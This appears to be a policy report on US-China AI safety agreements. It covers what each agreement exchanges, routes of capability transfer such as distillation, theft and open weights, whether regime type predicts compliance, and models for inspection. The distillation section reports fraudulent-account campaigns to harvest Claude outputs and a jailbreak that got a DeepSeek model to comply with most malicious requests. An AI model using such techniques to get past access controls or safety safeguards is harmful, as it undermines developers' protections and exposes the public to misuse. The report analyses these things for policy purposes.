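| Agreement | Parties | What crosses the border | Any check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Shared aims, followed by joint reviews of mostly published research | No |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | United States, China | Each side's account of its approach to risk | None; the talks produced no commitments |
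| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | United States, China | A promise | No |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | United States, China | Views on risks and benefits, possibly testing practices | No |
| Incident channel, 2026 | United States, China | Notice of serious incidents, with undefined contents | No |
| Shenzhen understandings, November 2026 | United States, China | A promise on military decisions (by the American account) and undefined "guardrails" | No |
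| Joint model testing, from 2024 | United States, Britain | Access to unreleased models, test methods, results and some staff contact | Testers check the models; nobody inspects the governments |
| Network of AI institutes, from 2024 | Ten founding members, without China | Test methods and results | Members compare results on the same models |
| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | United States and its partners | Investment and supply-chain plans | No published system |
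| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | G20 members, including the United States and China | Reports of risks and incidents, if members agree | Independent checks proposed |

Allies can be fairly confident in the information they share, even though they don't inspect each other's governments any more than rivals do, because two teams that test the same model soon notice if one of them is hiding or inventing results. The American and Chinese governments have no joint work that could expose this kind of deception.

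### What China could have learned

Nothing in the published terms suggests that the United States has transferred significant AI technology to China through these agreements. Most of the terms are promises and descriptions of policy, which do not help anyone train a model. From what has been published, American companies revealed more about their models to British officials in one joint test than the American government has to China in three years of talks.

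The public record is limited, though. China's foreign ministry summarised the Washington summit in about a page, and the governments have published no transcript or list of attendees for the September dialogue. Congress learned what Loral had sent to China only because someone found out about a fax. The lack of detail about the AI talks could mean that officials shared nothing technical, or that they shared something and preferred not to mention it.

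A few kinds of undisclosed exchange would change the conclusion. The most likely of these is that Bessent's "best practices" included the riskiest parts of a test to share, such as its questions or elicitation techniques. Officials might also have described a particular accident in enough detail for engineers to copy the model's design or safeguards. A private promise to license more chips in return for progress on safety would matter most, but the tighter restrictions before Shenzhen make one unlikely.

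A list of delegates would help outsiders judge whether technical knowledge was shared. If only trade officials and diplomats attended, they probably had little to give away. If engineers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or from American companies took part, Congress would have good reason to ask which documents they brought. The governments could publish the agenda and the names of the agencies involved without revealing anything sensitive.

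### Allies first

Supporters of an alliance-first approach want democracies to agree on tests and safety rules among themselves before they bring in China. They can point to the American and British institutes, which tested an unreleased model about half a year after signing an agreement, while the American and Chinese governments needed more than two years to hold a second official dialogue. Allies can also share the dangerous details that make a test useful, such as the questions a would-be weapon-maker would ask. Once allies have agreed on methods, they could offer China the parts that are safer to share, instead of negotiating every detail with a rival from the start.

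Under this approach, allies depend heavily on the United States because almost all the models worth testing before release are American. The suspended British deal shows how quickly Washington can withdraw cooperation, and in 2026 American officials also withheld access to some models from other countries. A government that relies on access to American models for its safety work might hesitate to criticise an American company.

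A bigger weakness is that China, the other main builder of frontier AI, would not help write the rules. A pact among allies would not stop a Chinese laboratory from releasing a dangerous model, which people in allied countries would also use. Excluding China may also confirm its suspicion that safety rules are a way to contain it. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese-led AI organisation, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

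Allies can partly make up for China's absence by testing its open-weight models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of several DeepSeek models. Using a common trick for getting past safeguards, the testers got one of them to comply with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The tests did not require Beijing's permission or give DeepSeek access to American models.

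Such tests come too late to prevent a release, and they will become harder if Chinese companies keep their best models closed. They also cannot reveal an accident inside a Chinese laboratory. The case for doing the detailed testing among allies is strong, but it does not justify delaying the incident channel with China until the allies have finished, because no ally can warn Washington about a Chinese system that only its developers have seen.

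## How AI capability reaches rivals without any agreement

Chinese developers were learning from American AI long before the two governments set up a channel to discuss its dangers. They query American models through customer accounts, download models that American companies publish, read American papers and hire people who have worked in American laboratories. A leak from safety talks does harm only if it gives the rival something it would not soon have had anyway. This additional gain, the marginal transfer, is the right measure of what an agreement gives away.

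Suppose an American engineer explains a training method to Chinese colleagues in month one, and a Chinese laboratory would have discovered it independently in month six. The leak saves five months on that method but less on the whole system, because a model depends on many methods. If ten methods contributed equally to a model's quality, having one of them five months early would put the Chinese model about half a month ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The advantage would disappear in month six.

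Other routes reduce the gain further. If there were a 70 percent chance that someone would publish the method in month two, the expected gain on that method would fall from 5 months to 2.2 (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5). But the gain can be larger than in this example. A laboratory that lacks only one method may gain the full five months on its whole system, and each month matters more if AI is speeding up research.

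### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer gives a stronger model many questions or tasks, discards the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on distillation. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and made 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models. They could then reuse the examples without querying OpenAI's models again.

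American companies say that Chinese developers also do this covertly and on a far larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June, it told US senators that it had linked another 25,000 accounts to Alibaba (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). Anthropic published higher figures in September (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). The table gives Anthropic's minimum counts.

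| Developer accused | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported from June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 28.8 million from 22 April to 5 June; 151 million from May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million from May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
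| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic holds the records. The company also competes with the firms it accuses and cites the campaigns as a reason for export controls. But OpenAI has made similar accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot in September.

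The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a developer gained. The Shanghai researchers built their training set from about 5,000 answers, and some of Moonshot's exchanges may not have been for training. Anthropic alleges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, that Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as coming from its own model, Kimi. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days.

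China's government has answered the accusations more fully than the companies have. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson who called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry said the claims were groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. AsiaOne reports that at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment. Alibaba did not respond to requests for comment from *Global Times* in June or from Reuters in November.

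Anthropic and the Chinese ministry agree that distillation is a legitimate technique. They disagree about using false accounts to distil a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use, which the ministry did not address in its answer.

### What distillation can and cannot copy

A developer can copy a stronger model's answers, style and, where the model displays them, reasoning steps. It can also have the stronger model grade answers, then train its own model by trial and error, reinforcing whatever earns high marks. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. New abilities can spread quickly this way. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

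Distillation does not give the developer the stronger model's weights or teach its engineers how to keep a large training run going. According to Reuters, it cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too heavily could come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

Anthropic thinks distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop its own models from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If so, refusing to discuss safety methods with Chinese developers would leave them with much of the copied capability but weaker safeguards. This supports sharing methods that make a model refuse dangerous requests, but not methods that also make it more capable.

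*Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) describes another Reuters review, of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Researchers linked to China's armed forces had used answers from American models to train smaller, specialised ones they could run on their own computers. An American official who worries that a safety exchange would help China's military therefore has to compare it with a route the military already uses.

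### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of running these campaigns and said distillation formed "the core" of the companies' strategy. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap between US and Chinese AI had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

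The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. The dates as printed cannot be right, because both American models came out after mid-2025 and R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. Their list of models for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a licence that lets anyone use them. These problems do not show that the main accusation is false, but the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI needs better evidence.

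The timing of China's progress suggests that distillation played a smaller role. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the American policy organisation SCSP, tracks the best American and Chinese models on an index combining more than 50 tests. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the distillation campaigns from "at least late 2024", so the known campaigns overlap with only the last few months of the narrowing, and they continued while the lead widened. Distillation may still have produced much of R1's jump, and earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed. SCSP says that test scores alone cannot separate distillation from China's own advances.

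In 2023, Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, reportedly barred the company's researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If ByteDance kept to the ban, the gap between its models and those of equally well-equipped Chinese competitors would show roughly how much distillation helps.

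### Papers and published models

Chinese and American developers gain capability from each other's published research without any deception. Nearly all leading Chinese language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers described in a 2017 paper. In 2024 DeepSeek published a way to train models by trial and error that takes less computing power. The developer compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that beat the group's average. American developers, including the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, adopted the method.

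Open-weight models transfer more capability than papers do, because anyone who downloads one can run, change and study a working system. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on an early version of Meta's Llama. In January 2025 DeepSeek released other Llama models that it had trained on answers from its R1 model, giving Americans access to a Chinese company's improvements to an American model.

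Chinese companies now publish the stronger open models. Moonshot AI released the 2.8 trillion weights of *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* on 4 November 2026, so an American laboratory can examine the model to see how Moonshot designed it.

If American and Chinese officials discussed how to test an open-weight model, they would reveal almost nothing about the model itself, because both sides could already examine it. But they could still reveal a secret technique for getting the best performance from it.

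### Joint research and researchers who move

Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries. The report's figures for AI safety show how often the two countries' scientists write papers together, but not who learned from whom, and they exclude 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. Joint papers are usually published, so any laboratory can read them. The extra knowledge that collaboration transfers is therefore what the partners learn before publication, along with the failed attempts and practical advice left out of the paper.

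China also has many researchers who could find a method without American help. EconoTimes cites a Carnegie Endowment analysis of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In its sample, 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. The more such researchers China has, the sooner one of them is likely to rediscover a method, and the less China gains if it leaks.

People who change jobs take tacit knowledge with them. In 2025 the Chinese company Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, an OpenAI researcher, and made him its chief AI scientist. Such moves are legal, and they can transfer more knowledge than many meetings between officials, because the researcher works on the new employer's problems every day.

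But fewer researchers have left the United States than a few famous cases suggest. Another Carnegie study found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China. These researchers did not gain their knowledge by working in American laboratories, though they may have learned from colleagues who had worked in them.

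### Theft

In the clearest court case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023 he had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins them into a supercomputer, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Such files contain some of the know-how that rivals cannot get from distillation or published weights. The verdict does not show that any Chinese laboratory used what he took to build a better model.

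Other known breaches had less to do with governments. In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its designs from employees' discussions. According to *The New York Times*, OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government. That same year Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted them online. That leak is relevant to joint safety research because it came from a group that had permission to use the model.

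None of these cases involved a foreign government taking a leading model's weights. A rival would gain more from such a theft than from almost any conversation, since it could run the model immediately. The theft could easily go unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a successful thief would want to keep it secret. In 2024, RAND researchers described 38 ways to steal weights, but court records cannot show how often anyone has succeeded. Smuggled and rented chips help China use whatever it obtains by these routes.

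### How far behind Chinese models are

Most current estimates of China's lag in AI compare open-weight models with closed ones. This comparison is a reasonable guide because the best open-weight models are Chinese. It overstates the lag if a Chinese company has a better closed model, and understates it if American companies have better models they haven't released.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. It compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newest Claude scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

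The lag behind Claude Fable 5.1 also depends on which date counts as Kimi K3.1 Pro's release. Raschka's method gives 64 days, counting to 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that customers could already use the model on 23 October. Counting to that date gives 52 days.

| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the first public closed model to match it | 93 days |
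| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models on an index of many tests | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, after January 2025 | Open and closed models on 9 tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| The same analysis | Open and closed models on 8 tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag on private tests is a reason not to rely on the shorter estimates. Developers can train on public questions or very similar ones, so a model may do better on a public test than on new problems. Distillation could have a similar effect if developers mostly copy the skills that popular tests measure.

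Kimi K3.1 Pro's standing also changed quickly. At its launch it scored 55 on a different Artificial Analysis index, above Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and three points below Claude Opus 5.5. Six weeks later it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). A single score can make China look nearly level or well behind, depending on whether it was taken just before or just after a major American release.

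If Chinese developers match most American advances within three to ten months, as these estimates suggest, a leaked method will usually save them no more time than that. Some secrets could last longer, because a developer can reach the same score by a different method and never discover the original.

### Whether another route would matter

Supporters of safety talks can argue that any leak from the talks would be tiny compared with what rivals gain through these routes. An incident notice contains a few facts about one failure, while Anthropic alone reports more than 150 million exchanges with Alibaba in three months. Stopping the talks would leave the larger routes open and lose whatever safety the talks offered.

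Opponents can answer that existing leaks are a reason to improve security, and they are right that a small leak still does harm when there are larger ones. Losing half a month, as in the example at the start, would use up about a sixth of a 93-day lead. The other routes reduce the harm from a new leak only if they carry the same knowledge. Learning a training method today gives a Chinese laboratory little advantage if it could read about the method next month. But distillation and published weights teach little about running a large training project, which engineers learn by working side by side. This know-how could be unusually valuable to a developer that already has the outputs of American models.

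The comparison therefore favours incident notices, talks about thresholds and work on open-weight models, which add almost nothing to what rivals already obtain. It gives much less support to long joint projects between engineers from leading laboratories, because a year of working in the same building could transfer knowledge that a competitor would not get from millions of queries to a model.

American laboratories could improve the estimate by recording, for each method they kept unpublished, how long it took a Chinese company to first describe or use it. If the typical delay was two months, even a careless remark would do little harm, but a delay of two years would make RAND's caution about technical subjects look much more sensible. The laboratories could report the delays to a government without naming the methods.

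A second test has already begun. Anthropic said in October that, in early results, new safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation is the main reason Chinese models are so close, the accused companies should fall further behind during 2027 and ByteDance should not, provided the accused companies don't switch to another American model or rely on answers they have stored. Safety talks would then need tighter limits, because secrets that no longer leaked by other routes would be more valuable. If the gap stays the same, Chinese developers are probably finding most methods themselves, and withholding those methods from safety talks would delay them less.

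## Whether regime type predicts who keeps an agreement

A safety agreement may be worth a small leak of technology if the other side keeps its part. Many Americans doubt that China would, partly because of how it is governed. They argue that a state without free elections, independent courts or a free press can cheat and hide it. Political scientists have tested versions of this claim on two centuries of alliances and treaties and found some support, but the results depend heavily on the kind of autocracy and the kind of promise.

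### Voters, politburos and broken promises

If the United States secretly trained a model larger than an agreement allowed, Congress or a company's investors would have to fund it, and hundreds of engineers would know, any of whom could talk to a reporter. China's leaders would run fewer of these risks if they did the same.

Democracies also change governments, and a new government can drop its predecessor's policies. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012 and faces no term limit, so he can keep a promise for longer than any American president, though he can also drop it whenever it stops suiting him.

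A leader's public commitment is easier to believe when breaking it would do the leader political damage at home, which political scientists call audience costs. If a president promises on television to cap the size of AI models and then abandons the cap, opponents can easily attack the reversal, and a foreign government that knows this has more reason to believe the promise. James Fearon, who developed the idea in 1994, was writing about threats in military crises, and he expected backing down to hurt democratic leaders more than authoritarian ones.

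Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that some autocrats pay as well, because they depend on generals or party officials who can remove them. Three conditions have to hold:

1. These insiders can act together against the leader, which is hard if the leader personally controls the secret police and their jobs.
2. They think worse of a leader who backs down than of one who never made the threat.
3. Foreign governments can see that the leader is vulnerable.

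The Soviet Union met the first condition in 1964, when party leaders secured the cooperation of the secret police and removed Nikita Khrushchev, but Saddam Hussein's Iraq did not meet it.

Weeks tested the argument on military disputes from 1946 to 1999. A country that believes a threat should be less likely to respond with force. After allowing for differences such as military strength, she estimated that countries responded with force to about 27 percent of threats from democracies and the same share from single-party states. The figure was 48 percent for dictators with personal control of the state and 44 percent for new democracies. The apparent advantage of democracies came from grouping all autocracies together.

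This evidence concerns public threats, which differ from a secret breach of an AI agreement. Chinese officials who knew about a hidden training run would probably be the ones running it, and they might approve of cheating a rival. American officials might approve too, but they would find it harder to keep the run secret. The political scientist Slantchev argues that citizens of either system learn too little to punish their leaders if they rely on politicians for information, and that a free press could tell them enough to do so. The press therefore probably matters more than elections for secret breaches.

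### Two centuries of alliances and treaties

Military alliances provide some of the best data, because historians can usually tell whether a country joined a war it had promised to join. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, studied commitments from 1816 to 1944 and found that states honoured about 75 percent of them. Nondemocratic states and major powers broke their promises more often, as did states whose power or way of making policy had changed since they signed. China is a nondemocratic major power, but the United States is a major power too, and AI could change the balance of power between them while an agreement is in force.

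Changes of leadership seem to threaten agreements less in democracies than in nondemocracies. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, examined alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. Nondemocratic states became more likely to end an alliance early when a leader with a different base of support took over, but the same change had no effect in democracies. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, reached a similar conclusion about foreign policy in general. A Chinese promise on AI may therefore be most at risk when Xi's successor takes over.

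Other researchers doubt that democracy explains these patterns. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *Careful Commitments*, studied alliance treaties signed between 1815 and 2003 and found that democracies more often promised one another only to consult in a crisis. That promise is easier to keep than a commitment to fight. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, objected that an alliance can last a long time without its members being reliable.

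In *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, Nieman and Gibler (2023) argue that democracies break fewer alliances because they cluster in peaceful regions, where their alliances are rarely tested. Suppose democracies and autocracies each have 100 alliances and break 40 percent of those that are tested. If attackers test 10 of the democratic alliances and 50 of the autocratic ones, democracies break 4 and autocracies break 20, although the two are equally reliable. Once Nieman and Gibler accounted for how dangerous a state's surroundings were, regime type no longer predicted which alliances failed. In a separate article, they point out that France, a democracy, abandoned democratic Czechoslovakia in 1938.

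Their objection is weaker against the 2003 study, which covered what allies did after war began. That study is therefore better evidence that democracies are more reliable, but its data end in 1944, five years before the Chinese Communist Party took power.

### What kind of autocracy China is

Chyzh (2014), in *Can you trust a dictator*, studied international treaties more broadly and found little or no difference between democracies and most autocracies. The exception was autocracies led by what she calls a "boss", a leader who personally dominates a ruling party. Bosses signed more agreements than democracies did and complied with fewer. Governments of every type were also less likely to comply when their partner was a boss, perhaps because they expected the partner to cheat.

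Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez reported in 2014 that single-party states cooperated more than autocracies built around one person. They used events that computers had extracted from news reports of the 1990s and early 2000s, and they measured how often states cooperated, not whether those states kept their agreements.

China does not fit neatly into either type. Mao Zedong personally dominated the party until he died in office in 1976. Later leaders shared more power with senior colleagues, and in 2002 Jiang Zemin handed over the party leadership on schedule. Xi has since abolished the presidential term limit, taken a third term as party leader and purged senior generals. The research gives little reason to expect worse compliance from China than from a democracy if China still counts as a single-party state, but good reason if Xi has become a boss. In that case, the research also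 suggests that Washington would be less likely to comply.

The subject of the treaty matters too. Hollyer and Rosendorff argue in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* that some authoritarian governments sign that treaty and then deliberately violate it to show opponents at home that they will do anything to stay in power. A signature alone is therefore weak evidence of good intentions. But torture mostly harms a government's own citizens, so other states have little reason to retaliate. A breach of an AI agreement would directly threaten the other party, which could respond by speeding up its own AI development.

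### The secret Soviet weapons programme

Critics of agreements with autocracies most often cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Soviet Union helped write it and was among the first to sign. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

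The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. By then Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists believed them. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

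An autocracy hid a huge breach for well over a decade, even after a fatal accident in a large city. The American record from the same years is much better, though imperfect. President Richard Nixon ordered the destruction of American toxin weapons in 1970, but CIA officers kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison. The agency found the poison in 1975, and a Senate committee questioned the officials responsible at public hearings a few months later.

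The Soviet Union behaved differently under a treaty with inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles and let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases. The Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles by 1991, while Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons program, was still running. Inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and later dated the tests to about 2008. Russia denied any breach.

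These cases suggest, but don't prove, that inspection mattered more than the type of government. Missiles are easier to count than germs. Russia had also become a more personal dictatorship by 2008, so Chyzh's account would fit the later breach too.

### American withdrawals

Chinese officials have their own reasons to doubt American promises. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and it shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium abroad. International inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the limits. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

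The Iran deal was a political agreement that the Senate had never approved, so a new president could easily abandon it. But the United States also left the Open Skies Treaty, which the Senate had approved. In May 2020 the Trump administration gave six months' notice of withdrawal, citing Russian limits on flights near Georgia and over Kaliningrad. Congress had required by law a 120-day wait before any such notice, but the administration did not wait. The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in 2021.

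*Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2025) used data from 1816 to 2023. It found that democracies belonged to more international organisations than autocracies did in the 1940s and 1950s and from the 1970s to the 1990s, but generally not after 2000.

An open exit is less dangerous than a secret breach because the other side knows it has happened. If the United States left an AI agreement with six months' notice, Chinese companies could prepare to resume their work on the day it ended, whereas a secret Chinese breach would give American companies no warning. But a partner that has already made concessions, as Iran had, can still lose what it was promised in return. Inspection would not prevent this, so China would need longer notice periods and an exchange of benefits in small steps, to keep either side from conceding much more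 than the other.

### China's promises on hacking and trade

In September 2015 Presidents Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies, or knowingly support such theft. The agreement did not cover spying for military or political purposes, and it had no procedure for deciding whether a particular theft was commercial.

Within weeks of the agreement, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to China had made new attempts to break into American technology and drug companies. In June 2016 another company, FireEye, found that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, starting in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye linked the fall to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and American criminal charges against Chinese officers. In late 2018 American officials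 said China was breaking the agreement, and the Justice Department charged two men it said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from companies around the world. China called the charges fabricated.

Most likely, commercial hacking fell for two or three years, partly because of the agreement, before China returned to it. China's incentives had changed by then. Xi had made the promise under threat of US sanctions, and by 2018 the two countries were in a trade war anyway. The 2015 promise was not kept separate from the economic contest. Thorbecke argues that talks on AI safety need to be, so that neither side can use them as a bargaining chip.

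China and the United States have both broken trade commitments. In January 2020 China promised to buy an additional $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. The economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought 57 percent of the total it had promised and none of the additional amount. The pandemic was part of the reason. In September 2020 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke the organisation's rules. The United States appealed, but the appeals body could not hear the case because Washington had blocked the appointment of its judges.

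### How much each side can see

Outsiders know more about what happens inside American AI companies than inside Chinese ones. Former employees give interviews, lawsuits bring internal emails into court, and California law protects staff who report serious dangers. *The New York Times* revealed a 2023 breach at OpenAI about a year later, which the company had not made public. A Chinese engineer could go to prison for telling a foreign newspaper about a secret project.

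The difference is smaller in some respects. Because many strong Chinese models are open-weight, Americans can study them more closely than Chinese engineers can study the leading American ones. Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai also publish accounts for their shareholders. The United States can also keep a military secret for years. Its F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, but the Air Force did not acknowledge it until 1988.

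A hidden project is the main worry for an agreement, and there the American side is probably easier to watch. Suppose the press and informants would reveal an American breach within a year 60 percent of the time and a Chinese one 20 percent of the time. If both governments want an 80 percent chance of catching the other, the inspectors have to catch half of the American breaches that everyone else misses. In China they have to catch three-quarters:

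| | American breach | Chinese breach |
|---|---|---|
| Press and informants reveal it | 60% | 20% |
| They miss it | 40% | 80% |
| Share of missed breaches inspectors must catch | 50% | 75% |
| Total chance of detection | 80% | 80% |

The figures are only illustrative, but they show why the United States would want more inspection than China needs. China is unlikely to accept stricter rules for itself alone, and inspection would harm it more because it has more secrets left to lose. The most likely compromise is to give both countries the same inspection rights, at the level the United States wants. American companies would then have to admit more inspectors than China needs.

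### How much regime type adds

Knowing a country's regime type helps a good deal in predicting whether it will keep a promise when a breach is easy to hide and nobody inspects, but very little when anyone can check, as with answering an emergency line or publishing a safety standard. American officials therefore have more reason to worry about a secret Chinese training run than Chinese officials have to worry about a secret American one.

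Inspection would remove much of that difference, because most of it comes from secrecy. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification can give each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. Some risk would remain even with good inspectors, because few people may be able to hold Xi to a promise and his successor may not feel bound by it. The United States poses a comparable risk because it has a habit of leaving agreements.

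Researchers could test this by comparing how well democracies and autocracies complied with arms control treaties that allow inspections and with those that don't. If autocracies did worse only under treaties without inspections, negotiators could concentrate on inspection and largely ignore regime type. If autocracies did worse under both kinds, the United States would have reason to demand safeguards beyond inspection, such as a schedule in which it gives up its own advantages only after China has acted.

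## How AI commitments could be checked without exposing secrets

Inspections could remove much of the secrecy that makes a rival's promises hard to trust, but inspectors might also learn things that help their own side. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. A state can nearly always prove it is keeping a promise by letting the other side look everywhere, but it refuses because an inspector who searches a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

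### How much an inspector may see

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state is tempted to arm in secret and another wants to stop it. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results also hold when both can arm. The model runs in short periods, which can be thought of as weeks, and five quantities decide whether the tempted state keeps its promise:

- τ is the chance that inspectors detect a week of secret arming.
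- λ is the chance that a week of secret arming succeeds.
- k is what that week costs.
- G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than after being caught and punished.
- S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war.

If next week's payoffs count as much as this week's, the state keeps its promise only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is S, the largest reward the other state could offer for good behaviour, multiplied by the chance that a cheating state loses it. The cheating state loses the reward if it arms successfully and this becomes obvious, or if it fails to arm and inspectors notice the attempt. The right side is the expected gain from a week of cheating.

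Suppose S is 10, G is 100, k is 0.5 and λ is 2 percent. A week of cheating then has an expected gain of 1.5, and inspectors need at least a 13 percent chance of detecting it. If cheating succeeds twice as fast, so that λ is 4 percent, they need a 32 percent chance.

The other condition protects the state that admits the inspectors:

F(τ) + R ≤ T

F(τ) is what the monitoring state could gain by using its inspectors' knowledge to attack or to win an arms race. It rises with τ because inspectors learn more when they see more. R is what the inspected state could gain by expelling the inspectors and then arming. T is everything the two states have to divide from then on. If F(τ) + R is greater than T, no division can satisfy both states, and one of them will break the deal.

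The first condition sets a minimum for τ and the second sets a maximum. A deal with inspectors is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If a state's own satellites and spies already reach the minimum, it doesn't need inspectors.

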